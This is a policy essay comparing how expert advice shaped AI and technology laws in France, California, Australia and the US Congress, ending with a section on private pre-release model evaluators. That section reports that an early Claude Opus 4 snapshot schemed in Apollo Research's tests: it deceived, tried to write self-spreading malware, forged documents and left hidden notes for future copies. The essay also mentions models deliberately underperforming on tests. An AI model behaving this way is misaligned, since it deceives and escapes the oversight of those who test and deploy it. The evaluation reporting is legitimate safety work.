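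The government presented the article as a narrow, temporary response to a practical problem. It said the Games would produce more camera images than officers could watch, and that the software would direct their attention without making decisions about anyone. It defended the June 2025 end date as necessary for a proper evaluation.

Civil liberties groups objected to permitting the technology at all. La Quadrature du Net (2023) told members of parliament that the choice of the Olympics was deliberate. It cited research on how the exceptional character of "mega-events" lets governments introduce exceptional policing, and argued that the bill would establish the technology permanently. Five associations, including the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (Human Rights League), made a joint submission to the Conseil constitutionnel, published as OLN (2023). Better safeguards could be unwelcome to such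 opponents, because safeguards made the article more likely to survive.

Renaissance Numérique (2023), a think tank, criticized the same law for revising the general rules on surveillance cameras without an assessment of whether the existing cameras were effective or worth their cost.

The text gives the critics some support. The article covered large sporting, recreational and cultural events generally, and it remained in force for more than six months after the Games. The Conseil d'État had wanted a more candid title because it counted 11 permanent articles in the draft and only eight limited to the Games. But the article had a fixed end date, and it did not permit every other use of such software. CNIL's *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024) gives the example of a town that wants to detect illegally dumped rubbish with its street cameras, which it may not do without a law that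 allows it. In December 2024, CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024) announced formal notices over the use of video analysis software by the state and municipalities. It repeated that real-time use outside the experiment was prohibited in principle unless the purpose was purely statistical.

The 2023 law authorised the experiment only until 31 March 2025, so Parliament would have to legislate again to continue it. The Conseil constitutionnel had already required Parliament to take account of the evaluation before making the system permanent, and in particular to weigh the software's intrusion on privacy against how well it had prevented threats to public order. The judges could then review the system again in light of the results. The evaluation that the Conseil d'État had designed as an adviser therefore became part of the constitutional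 test for any permanent scheme, although the judges did not specify how effective the software would have to be.

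## Expert advice before decisions on AI law in California and Australia

In France, advisers examined a draft that ministers had already decided to put to Parliament. California's governor asked for advice after he had rejected one bill and before legislators had settled on a replacement. His experts could therefore influence the aims of the next bill rather than correct a draft.

### The bill that Newsom rejected

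SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, summarises what SB 1047 would have required. Developers would have had to take safety measures before training began, including a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to hire independent auditors, who would have followed standards set by a new state Board of Frontier Models. If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing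 used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

Each developer would have judged its own model and could have released it without a regulator's approval, so this was not binding review. The state attorney general could have asked a court to intervene if a developer broke the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could make the public feel safer than it was. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of how people used it. He wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

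The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. But Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did not act. These statements made it harder for him to reject every later bill. On the day of the veto, he also announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

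### The working group

Newsom chose three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. As governor, Newsom would also decide whether to sign any bill that followed their advice.

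Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 18 March 2025, after 24 named outside experts had reviewed it, and invited comments through an online form. They received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and non-governmental organisations. The final version, published on 17 June, added new evidence that models might help novices obtain dangerous weapons, stronger criticism of rules based only on computing power, and more on the risks of models that companies use internally. The researchers summarised the comments without saying who had made them, so it is hard to tell which changes companies had asked for.

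The authors took no position on any bill, but their answer to Newsom's demand for evidence made early legislation easier to defend. They argued that evidence includes history, modelling and simulation as well as harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage.

They also argued that the developers held much of the missing evidence. A 2024 transparency index gave major developers average scores of 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. If legislators waited for better evidence before making any rules, they might never get it. The group therefore favoured laws that would produce evidence by requiring companies to publish information and report incidents, and by making outside testing easier.

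To show what can go wrong, the report used the history of tobacco and oil companies, which knew more about the harm their products did than they told the public. Some commenters thought this unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. The authors, who called their approach "trust but verify", replied in effect that they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies, and that it would become clear over time whether the companies kept their public commitments.

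### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes it as largely a measure to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and reports that some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing requirements. Wiener seems to have been open to adding more to the bill, since he said at the time that he was "closely monitoring" the working group, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

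The state Senate passed this modest version by 37 votes to none on 28 May. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that greatly expanded it. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments would codify the working group's recommendations. The last amendments followed on 5 September. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 45 to 7, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate accepted it by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

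The table compares the advice with the law.

| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish more about safety, security and testing, and also about the sources of training data and the use of models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. Nothing on data sources or actual use |
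| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangerous conduct even if it breaks no law | Protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger. Contractors are left out |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public may report |
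| Third-party assessment | "Essential", with legal protection for independent researchers | Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators but need not use any. No protection for researchers |
| Thresholds | Do not rely on computing power alone, be wary of company size, and make the measures easy to change | Computing power decides who is covered, and revenue decides who has the heavier duties. A state department recommends changes every year |

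SB 53 follows the advice on incident reporting most closely, including the combination of compulsory and voluntary reports. It also follows the advice to start with a narrow definition, though its definition may be too narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if the theft results in death or injury. The working group had hoped that reports would help the government find risks early, but under this rule the government may not learn of a theft until someone has been hurt.

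Legislators did not follow the report's advice on thresholds. The report had cautioned against basing them on the developer's size, as three opponents, CalChamber and two technology trade associations, pointed out in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Small companies can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and a revenue threshold might miss them.

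The same provision casts doubt on Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its heavier duties for companies with large revenues, so it was no better at catching small but dangerous models. If missing those models had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. It is more likely that he signed SB 53 because it demanded much less of the companies it covered. It had no ban on releasing dangerous models, no Board of Frontier Models and no compulsory shutdown mechanism.

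### The audits that disappeared

The February bill contained no audits. A later version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the amendments of 5 September removed them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection puts this first in a list of changes made to "address opposition concerns", and notes that the audits had been in line with the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Some of the other changes in the list also weakened parts of the bill that reflected the advice:

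- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, including outside testers and auditors.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of the models they use internally. They would send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office instead.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology would only recommend adjustments, and the legislature would decide.

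The last of these turned a binding power into an advisory one. The working group had asked for mechanisms to update the thresholds as technology changed. A yearly recommendation is one such mechanism, but it is much slower than a binding power if the legislature is busy or divided.

Removing the audits did not directly contradict the report. Bommasani and colleagues argued that outside assessors bring more people, more varied backgrounds and more independence than a developer's own staff or contractors can, but they did not recommend a compulsory yearly audit or a date for one. They also recorded complaints that the field was immature, with no agreed standards and poor access to models. A legislator could have used those complaints to argue for delay, although the deleted clause had already given auditors more than four years to prepare.

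SB 53 followed the "trust" part of the group's "trust but verify" slogan more fully than the "verify" part. Anthropic, the only frontier developer that the committee lists as a supporter, said the bill implemented "trust but verify" through disclosure rather than the prescriptive technical mandates of the year before. But the report described disclosure as often insufficient without a separate way to check it. Under SB 53, that checking depends largely on employees who are willing to come forward and on penalties for false statements. These may deter a company from lying about its tests, but they are not much help if the company doesn't realize that a test is flawed.

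### Did the report produce the law?

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* states that SB 53 "enacts recommendations" of the group. In a letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the co-sponsors called the group's report the foundation of the bill and matched the bill's clauses to passages in the report. But the bill's supporters were writing while they still needed the signature of the governor who had commissioned the report, so they would have had good reason to credit it even if they had written the bill without it.

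Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called the signing the conclusion of a "multi-year campaign of advocacy". The organisation had co-sponsored the earlier SB 1047, and its *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) called the veto of that bill a lost opportunity. Several parts of SB 53 come from SB 1047, including the whistleblower protections, the published safety documents and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. The short-lived audit provision also came from SB 1047. Wiener therefore did not need the expert panel to suggest any of these measures.

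New York offers a rough idea of what might have happened without the report. In 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also requires safety frameworks and incident reports and protects whistleblowers, so a similar law was evidently possible without an expert group appointed by the governor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found three features in SB 53 that the New York bill lacked: a transparency report for each released model, internal channels for reporting dangers, and the yearly review of definitions. The working group had recommended measures of all three kinds, so these are the changes the report most likely caused. The New York bill was stricter in other ways, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

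The comparison with New York suggests that the report affected the details of California's law more than whether the state passed one. This evidence is weak, because New York is only one state and the California report discusses the New York proposals.

The report probably also made Newsom more likely to sign. He had vetoed one bill for lack of evidence and then commissioned the evidence, so it would have been awkward for him to veto a second bill based on it. His office drew on the report to explain his decision. Bommasani and colleagues had written that California could provide "a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states and spoke of "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". The Office of the Governor of California (2025) also published a statement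 by the three leaders with its announcement, although their report had endorsed no bill.

Company lobbying explains some changes to the bill that the report does not. For example, the report contains no reason to cut the maximum penalty by 90 per cent or to raise the revenue threshold fivefold. Opponents of the bill cited the report where it helped them, as they did on company size. Both sides could quote it, and neither could easily dismiss it because the governor had asked for it. Its advice had no legal force, but the governor had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills and could veto another.

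### Australia's advice to wait

Australia's government first made a stronger proposal, then dropped it. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, the industry department published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models. They included risk management, testing, human oversight and an assessment of the developer's compliance. The paper left open whether to amend existing laws or pass a new AI act.

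In an interim report of August 2025 on data and digital technology, the Productivity Commission advised the Australian government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. The Commission is a permanent public body, staffed largely by economists, that holds inquiries at the government's request and has no power over legislation. It argued that many harms from AI are familiar ones, such as fraud or discrimination, which existing laws may already cover. It wanted the government to fill any gaps with rules that apply to every technology if possible, and to make rules specific to AI only as a last resort. The Commission worried about the cost of regulating too early, since it estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

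The National AI Plan of December 2025 took much the same approach. It relied on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute, and did not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails.

The order of events fits the view that the Commission persuaded the government, but the government may already have been losing interest. Ed Husic, the minister responsible for the guardrails, lost his post after the election in May 2025, three months before the interim report. His successor, Tim Ayres, was more cautious about new legislation, and business groups were lobbying against a separate AI act.

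The government's response to another idea in the same report suggests that the Commission's authority alone was not enough to persuade it. The Commission had asked for views on an exception to copyright law that would let AI developers train models on protected works. Writers, musicians and publishers objected strongly, and in October the government ruled the exception out. It therefore accepted the Commission's thinking where industry agreed and few groups organised against it, but rejected it where organised opposition was strong. The advice on guardrails may mainly have given ministers a respectable reason for a decision they already preferred.

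Critics of that decision, including Husic, wanted a single act for the whole economy instead of a series of amendments to separate laws. Their strongest argument is that laws against fraud or discrimination mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, while the guardrails would have required testing beforehand. The Commission answered that the government should first establish where existing law falls short, because a general act might burden many harmless uses of AI to prevent a few dangerous ones.

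### A temporary group and a standing body

Both bodies faced what Bommasani and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but by the time the evidence is good it may be too late. The California group recommended rules that would produce more evidence, while the Productivity Commission recommended reviewing existing laws before making any new rules. Such a review can show whether a court could punish a certain kind of harm, but not what an unreleased model can do, because the developer has that information. The California approach is better suited to filling that gap, though it does little for a country that mostly uses models developed elsewhere and may not be able to get much information from their developers.

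Their instructions also help explain why they disagreed. Newsom asked for help with guardrails after promising that California would have some, so the group he asked was unlikely to recommend doing nothing. The Australian treasurer asked the Commission how to raise productivity, which made it unlikely to begin by recommending a new system of regulation.

A standing body has the advantage of existing independently of any one politician's difficulty with a bill. It can also return to a subject and correct its earlier advice. The California group finished its report before legislators removed the audits, and it had no formal role in reviewing the amendments. Committee staff noted that removing the audits departed from the group's advice in their analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the day before the Assembly voted.

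## Technology assessment and cost estimates in the US Congress

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as a standing adviser on technology and stopped funding it in 1995. Congress still has the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost the federal government. Neither office has ever been able to block a bill, but Congress's budget rules attach consequences to CBO's estimates, whereas committees could always vote without waiting for OTA.

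### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to rely on the executive branch for scientific advice. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often took expert testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was supposed to give Congress an independent source of advice.

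According to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set the office's policies and appointed its director. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director could request a study. The chair could also act for the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members, and the director had to consult the board first.

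Staff then defined the question with the help of a panel and outside contractors, gathered evidence and expert opinion, and sent the draft for peer review. The law barred OTA from running laboratories but required government agencies to provide information on request. The finished report compared options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this suited members of Congress, many of whom want to know the pros and cons of each option without being told what to do.

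The office was small. Its annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and for its last decade Congress capped its staff at 143, not counting contractors. It produced about 750 documents, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

### A vaccine study and a change to Medicare

When Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965, it excluded vaccines. In April 1978, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began a small study of a new vaccine against pneumococcal bacteria, a common cause of pneumonia. OTA published *A Review of Selected Federal Vaccine and Immunization Policies* in September 1979. The report compared the costs and health effects of vaccinating people with those of treating the disease when it occurred, first for society as a whole and then for Medicare alone. The main calculation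 assumed that these bacteria caused 15 per cent of pneumonia cases, and that the vaccine worked in 80 per cent of people and protected them for eight years. The analysts then varied these assumptions to see how much the results changed.

Congress passed the coverage law in December 1980, and on 1 July 1981 the vaccine became the first preventive technology that Medicare covered. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Update of Federal Activities Regarding the Use of Pneumococcal Vaccine* (1984) records that Congress "referred to" OTA's 1979 report while deliberating. This is OTA's account of its own influence, and legislators may refer to a report because it supports what they already want to do. Still, the 1979 report appeared 15 months before the law and addressed the question Congress had to decide, including what Medicare would spend.

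The influenza case suggests that the analysis was not enough by itself. The 1979 report had noted that influenza vaccine was probably cost-effective too, and a House committee asked for a similar study of it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Cost Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccination* (1981) used much the same computer model. *Adult Immunization Priorities in the United States* cites both studies as evidence that vaccinating people over 65 is cost-effective. Yet Medicare did not cover influenza vaccine for all older people until 1993. One possible reason for the delay is that people need the vaccine every year, which makes coverage a larger commitment.

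OTA also later checked its forecast, which few bodies that assess bills seem to do. By 1984, newer data suggested that the bacteria caused closer to 10 than 15 per cent of pneumonia cases. The estimate of the vaccine's effectiveness still looked reasonable. Only about a quarter of older people may have had the vaccine, so OTA concluded that Medicare coverage would not get the rest vaccinated without further efforts.

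### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised a smaller government. Critics of OTA said it was slow, duplicated other agencies' work, and was biased against conservative policies.

The complaint that OTA was slow had some merit. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many reports arrived well after the decisions. OTA's defenders replied that it also gave briefings and testimony and wrote shorter papers. The vaccine update, for example, took about five months. Representative Rush Holt's claim that the reports were so timely that many were still useful in 2006 does not answer the complaint, because a report can be useful for decades and still miss the vote it was meant to inform. Germany offers better evidence that such an office need not be slow. Its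 parliament kept a similar body, which published a study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

Representative Ron Packard argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had science staff who could do the same work as OTA. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that the critics' concerns about duplication were strikingly similar to those raised when Congress first considered creating the office. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican member of OTA's board, replied that 58 per cent of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4 per cent at GAO, and that GAO relied on OTA's work for the technical parts of its own studies. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), an article in favour of reviving the office, quotes him at length.

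Later events mostly support Grassley. In 2001, Congress had to tell GAO to try technology assessment as a pilot project, which would not have been necessary if GAO had already been doing the same work in 1995. GAO completed only 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019.

The charge of bias came largely from OTA's work on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director commended OTA's study, though Heritage thought they were also unsympathetic to missile defence. Granger Morgan, a former staff member, believes this highly visible work helped get the office into trouble. The office had a board with equal numbers from each party, but that was evidently not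 enough to protect it.

Congress closed the office by ending its funding, without having to repeal the 1972 law that authorises it. That law is still in force.

### Estimates that trigger budget rules

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates a bill's effect on the federal budget and does not recommend whether to pass it. Its *Commerce and Consumer Regulatory Legislation* (2025) covered 17 bills that a House committee had approved in April. CBO found that seven would change federal revenue or certain kinds of spending by insignificant amounts. Even these changes were enough to bring the bills under "pay-as-you-go" procedures, which are meant to make Congress offset new costs. CBO's estimates can also come late, and the House had already passed 11 of the 17 bills when CBO published these on 27 June.

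The figures matter most in reconciliation, a fast procedure for budget legislation. Congress gives each committee a target for savings or new spending, and CBO's estimates show whether the committee has met it. In 2025, Republicans used reconciliation to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law.

One part of that law required the government to make more radio frequencies available for commercial use, mainly by auctioning licences. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) explained its estimate in the following way:

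1. It counted the years from 2025 to 2034, the period that Congress had set for the committees' targets.
2. It included $50 million for studying the frequencies, which the government would spend gradually over the decade.
3. It estimated when the auction money would arrive. Its yearly totals imply $200 million in 2026, a peak of $22.2 billion in 2032 and $6.4 billion in 2034, or $85 billion altogether.
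4. It subtracted the cost from the receipts, leaving $84.95 billion in savings.

About three-quarters of the savings came after 2030. If the auctions had been delayed by several years, the government might have received the same money, but less would have counted towards the target. Drafters can therefore improve a bill's score by changing its dates as well as its substance.

Committees seem to draft measures to fit their budget targets. The American Action Forum, a think tank, compared the targets with CBO's estimates of the final law. The Armed Services Committee could add $150 billion to deficits, and CBO estimated that its measures would add $149.5 billion. A target gives drafters a reason to change a text before anyone formally objects to it, much as the resubmission rule does for European impact assessments.

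But Congress still passed a reconciliation law in 2025 that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over the decade, before interest. CBO's *Potential Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of a Bill to Provide Reconciliation* (2025) discussed the automatic spending cuts that an earlier version of the bill could trigger, but Congress can cancel such cuts by passing another law. CBO's influence depends on rules that Congress can change or set aside.

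### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

The same legislation included a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters put it in a budget reconciliation bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes to end debate.

In return for this advantage, the Byrd Rule lets senators object to provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision breaks the rule. The presiding officer makes the formal ruling and can reject the advice, but rarely does. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats.

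The original text, published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025), put the ban in a part of the bill that also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, partly by buying AI. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* suggested that the money might make the ban relevant enough to the budget. The connection was weak because the ban would have applied to every state, whether or not it received any money. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May.

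Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition of federal funding. Axios (2025) reported on 5 June that under his first version, states that regulated AI could not draw on $500 million in new money for a broadband programme. Inside Global Tech (2025), a law firm's blog, explains that Cruz made this change because he expected a problem with the Byrd Rule. The change was the largest made to the text, and it is a clear anticipation effect because it came before the parliamentarian gave her advice.

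The drafters also needed the provision to have a score. By 23 June, they had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million for contracts related to AI infrastructure. Axios (2025) reported that this helped the provision pass the parliamentarian's review, because individual parts of it now had a CBO score showing a small effect on the budget. The report relies on unnamed sources but is plausible, because the Byrd Rule requires a real connection to the budget and new spending helps to supply one. The score could not show whether a decade without state AI laws would be good for the public.

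The parliamentarian approved the provision on 21 June, but a dispute followed over how much money it affected. The broadband programme already had $42.45 billion. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the government could withdraw existing grants and attach the AI condition when it reissued them. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. The parliamentarian reopened her review and called for a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). On 27 June, Senate Democrats announced her new advice, quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), that the provision complied as long as its conditions applied only to the new money.

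This was a major difference for the states, because a state that wanted to keep its AI laws would have had to give up only a share of $500 million, about 1.2 per cent of the sum that Cantwell thought was at risk. It is doubtful whether the drafters achieved this limit. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) found that the text of 30 June would probably still have affected the whole programme. They also thought that AI companies could have used it to fight state laws in court, which would have made it more than a funding condition between the federal government and a state.

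### What the advice changed and what politics changed

Because of the Byrd Rule, the ban became a condition that states could refuse instead of a direct prohibition, and the parliamentarian tried to limit what states would lose by refusing. Her advice left the provision in the text, and Cruz cited that advice as a reason to vote for it, saying "The issue is settled" in a statement published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

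The opposition came from both parties and was mostly about whether states should be free to regulate AI. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley had said they did not support the provision, and a petition against it had more than 60,000 signatures by 23 June. A later text published by Senator Blackburn's office cut the pause from ten years to five. The Byrd Rule did not require this change, so it was probably a political concession.

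On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and passed the rest of the bill later that day. If all the Democrats supported removal, they needed only four Republican votes, but at least 52 Republicans joined them. Fewer Republicans than that had probably objected from the start, because senators have little reason to defend a provision that is about to lose. The House vote in May doesn't measure support for the provision well either, because members were voting on the entire bill.

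If the parliamentarian had advised against the provision, it would almost certainly have been dropped without this vote, and her influence would have looked decisive. Her favourable advice left the decision to the senators. The argument over broadband money may have helped the opponents by making senators worry that their states could lose grants, but the provision faced serious opposition before she reopened her review.

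### Proposals for new advisers

Congress is now considering much more detailed AI legislation. In June 2026, two representatives released a draft law on frontier models, the Great American AI Act, that is almost 270 pages long. Transformer reports that briefings sponsored by AI companies fill much of the gap in legislators' technical knowledge. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019, and it has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

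Two of the main proposals come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it. A third comes from supporters of OTA.

| Proposal | Status | Would it review bills? |
|---|---|---|
| Tech FUTURES Act: a statutory technology assessment office in GAO | Draft seeking sponsors in July 2026 | It could explain a bill's purpose and effect, but would not have to review every bill |
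| Tech CONNECT Act: a congressional science and technology adviser | Published as a draft in 2026 | No specific duty to do so; it would give general advice and make assessments on request |
| A revived and faster OTA | Introduced in three earlier Congresses; supporters said in late 2025 that they would try again | No; it would assess technologies and give advice |

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would give GAO's existing team a basis in law and allow it to hire specialists in AI and other fields. The team could examine technology proposals from the president or federal agencies when a committee or any member of Congress asked. The commission's summary describes the team as a permanent office and says the bill would appropriate $13.4 million a year. But the draft text would require Congress to renew the office after ten years, and it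 only authorises the money, so a later Congress could decline to provide it, which is how OTA closed. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's entire budget by about half, so this is a real risk.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would have the leaders of the two chambers appoint an adviser for five years from six candidates, all from GAO's team or the Congressional Research Service. The adviser would answer requests, arrange monthly briefings with input from technology industry leaders, and help committees recruit experts. Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by its own resolution. The adviser would therefore have less protection than OTA's director had, since a party with a majority in one chamber could act alone, whereas on OTA's board it would have needed at least one vote from the other party.

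The proposal to revive OTA answers the old complaints most directly. Under the version introduced in the 2023–24 Congress, any member could ask the board for a study, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a summary from Representative Takano's office. Staff could give briefings without waiting for the board, and would have to share preliminary findings during long studies. The office would also have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication. But money remains the obstacle. The House approved $6 million for OTA in 2019, but the final budget contained nothing for it. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks an equivalent office would now cost nearly $100 million a year.

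None of the three proposals would require a committee to get technical advice before voting or to respond to the advice it received. Faster reports would help members who wanted to use them, but a committee could still go ahead without one, and no budget rule would let its opponents object.

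## Private evaluators that test models before release

Most private evaluators of AI models are small nonprofits. METR measures how far AI models can work without human help, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or sabotage the people in charge of them. These evaluators generally have no legal right to information from developers, whereas the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment required federal agencies to give it information. Private evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, usually under contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the contract terms.

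### From contract to publication

OpenAI, unusually, has published some of its contract terms, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Outside teams sign a non-disclosure agreement before receiving early versions of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Some teams test a version with fewer safeguards, because they would learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refused to discuss them. Others may read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that it is deliberately doing badly on a test.

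Outside teams tested GPT-5 for deception and for its ability to hack, plan laboratory work and work alone for long periods. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a version that never refuses, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

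An evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo have published reports after such a review. But the contract defines confidential information broadly, to include the evaluator's own work, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model or snapshot that the public cannot yet use. An evaluator that finds a serious flaw in an early snapshot may therefore need permission to describe it even after the company has released a later version. One of the published clauses lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

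OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.

The developer then decides what to do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the release decision. The evaluator has no vote in that decision, and outsiders often can't tell who does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 developers. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

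### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic contracted Apollo to test an early snapshot of its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published a summary of the results in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

Apollo placed the snapshot in invented situations, mostly with instructions to pursue some goal "at any cost", and looked for deception and sabotage. It found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had previously studied. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally.

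Anthropic did not dispute the findings, which largely matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed them mostly to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts (standing instructions from a business building on the model). While investigating, it found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to the training, after which the model very rarely followed such instructions.

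Anthropic released the model in May 2025 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It wrote that similar scenarios in its own automated audits led it to believe the final model would behave roughly like other models already in use. In a forum discussion titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one participant called the decision not to bring Apollo back "a strange choice", but thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable steps against them.

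Apollo's advice may not have changed what Anthropic released. Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot of the model, and Anthropic released a different version. But Anthropic tested the model throughout its later training and had already noticed the same problem. Its own reasons to fix the flaw (D in the earlier rule) may have been enough. The system card also gives no sign that Anthropic ever planned to release the early snapshot.

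Apollo may still have made a difference. Anthropic hired it to reduce the risk of blind spots, and an outside warning can help employees who want more time to fix a model. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here, and they know about the advice only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

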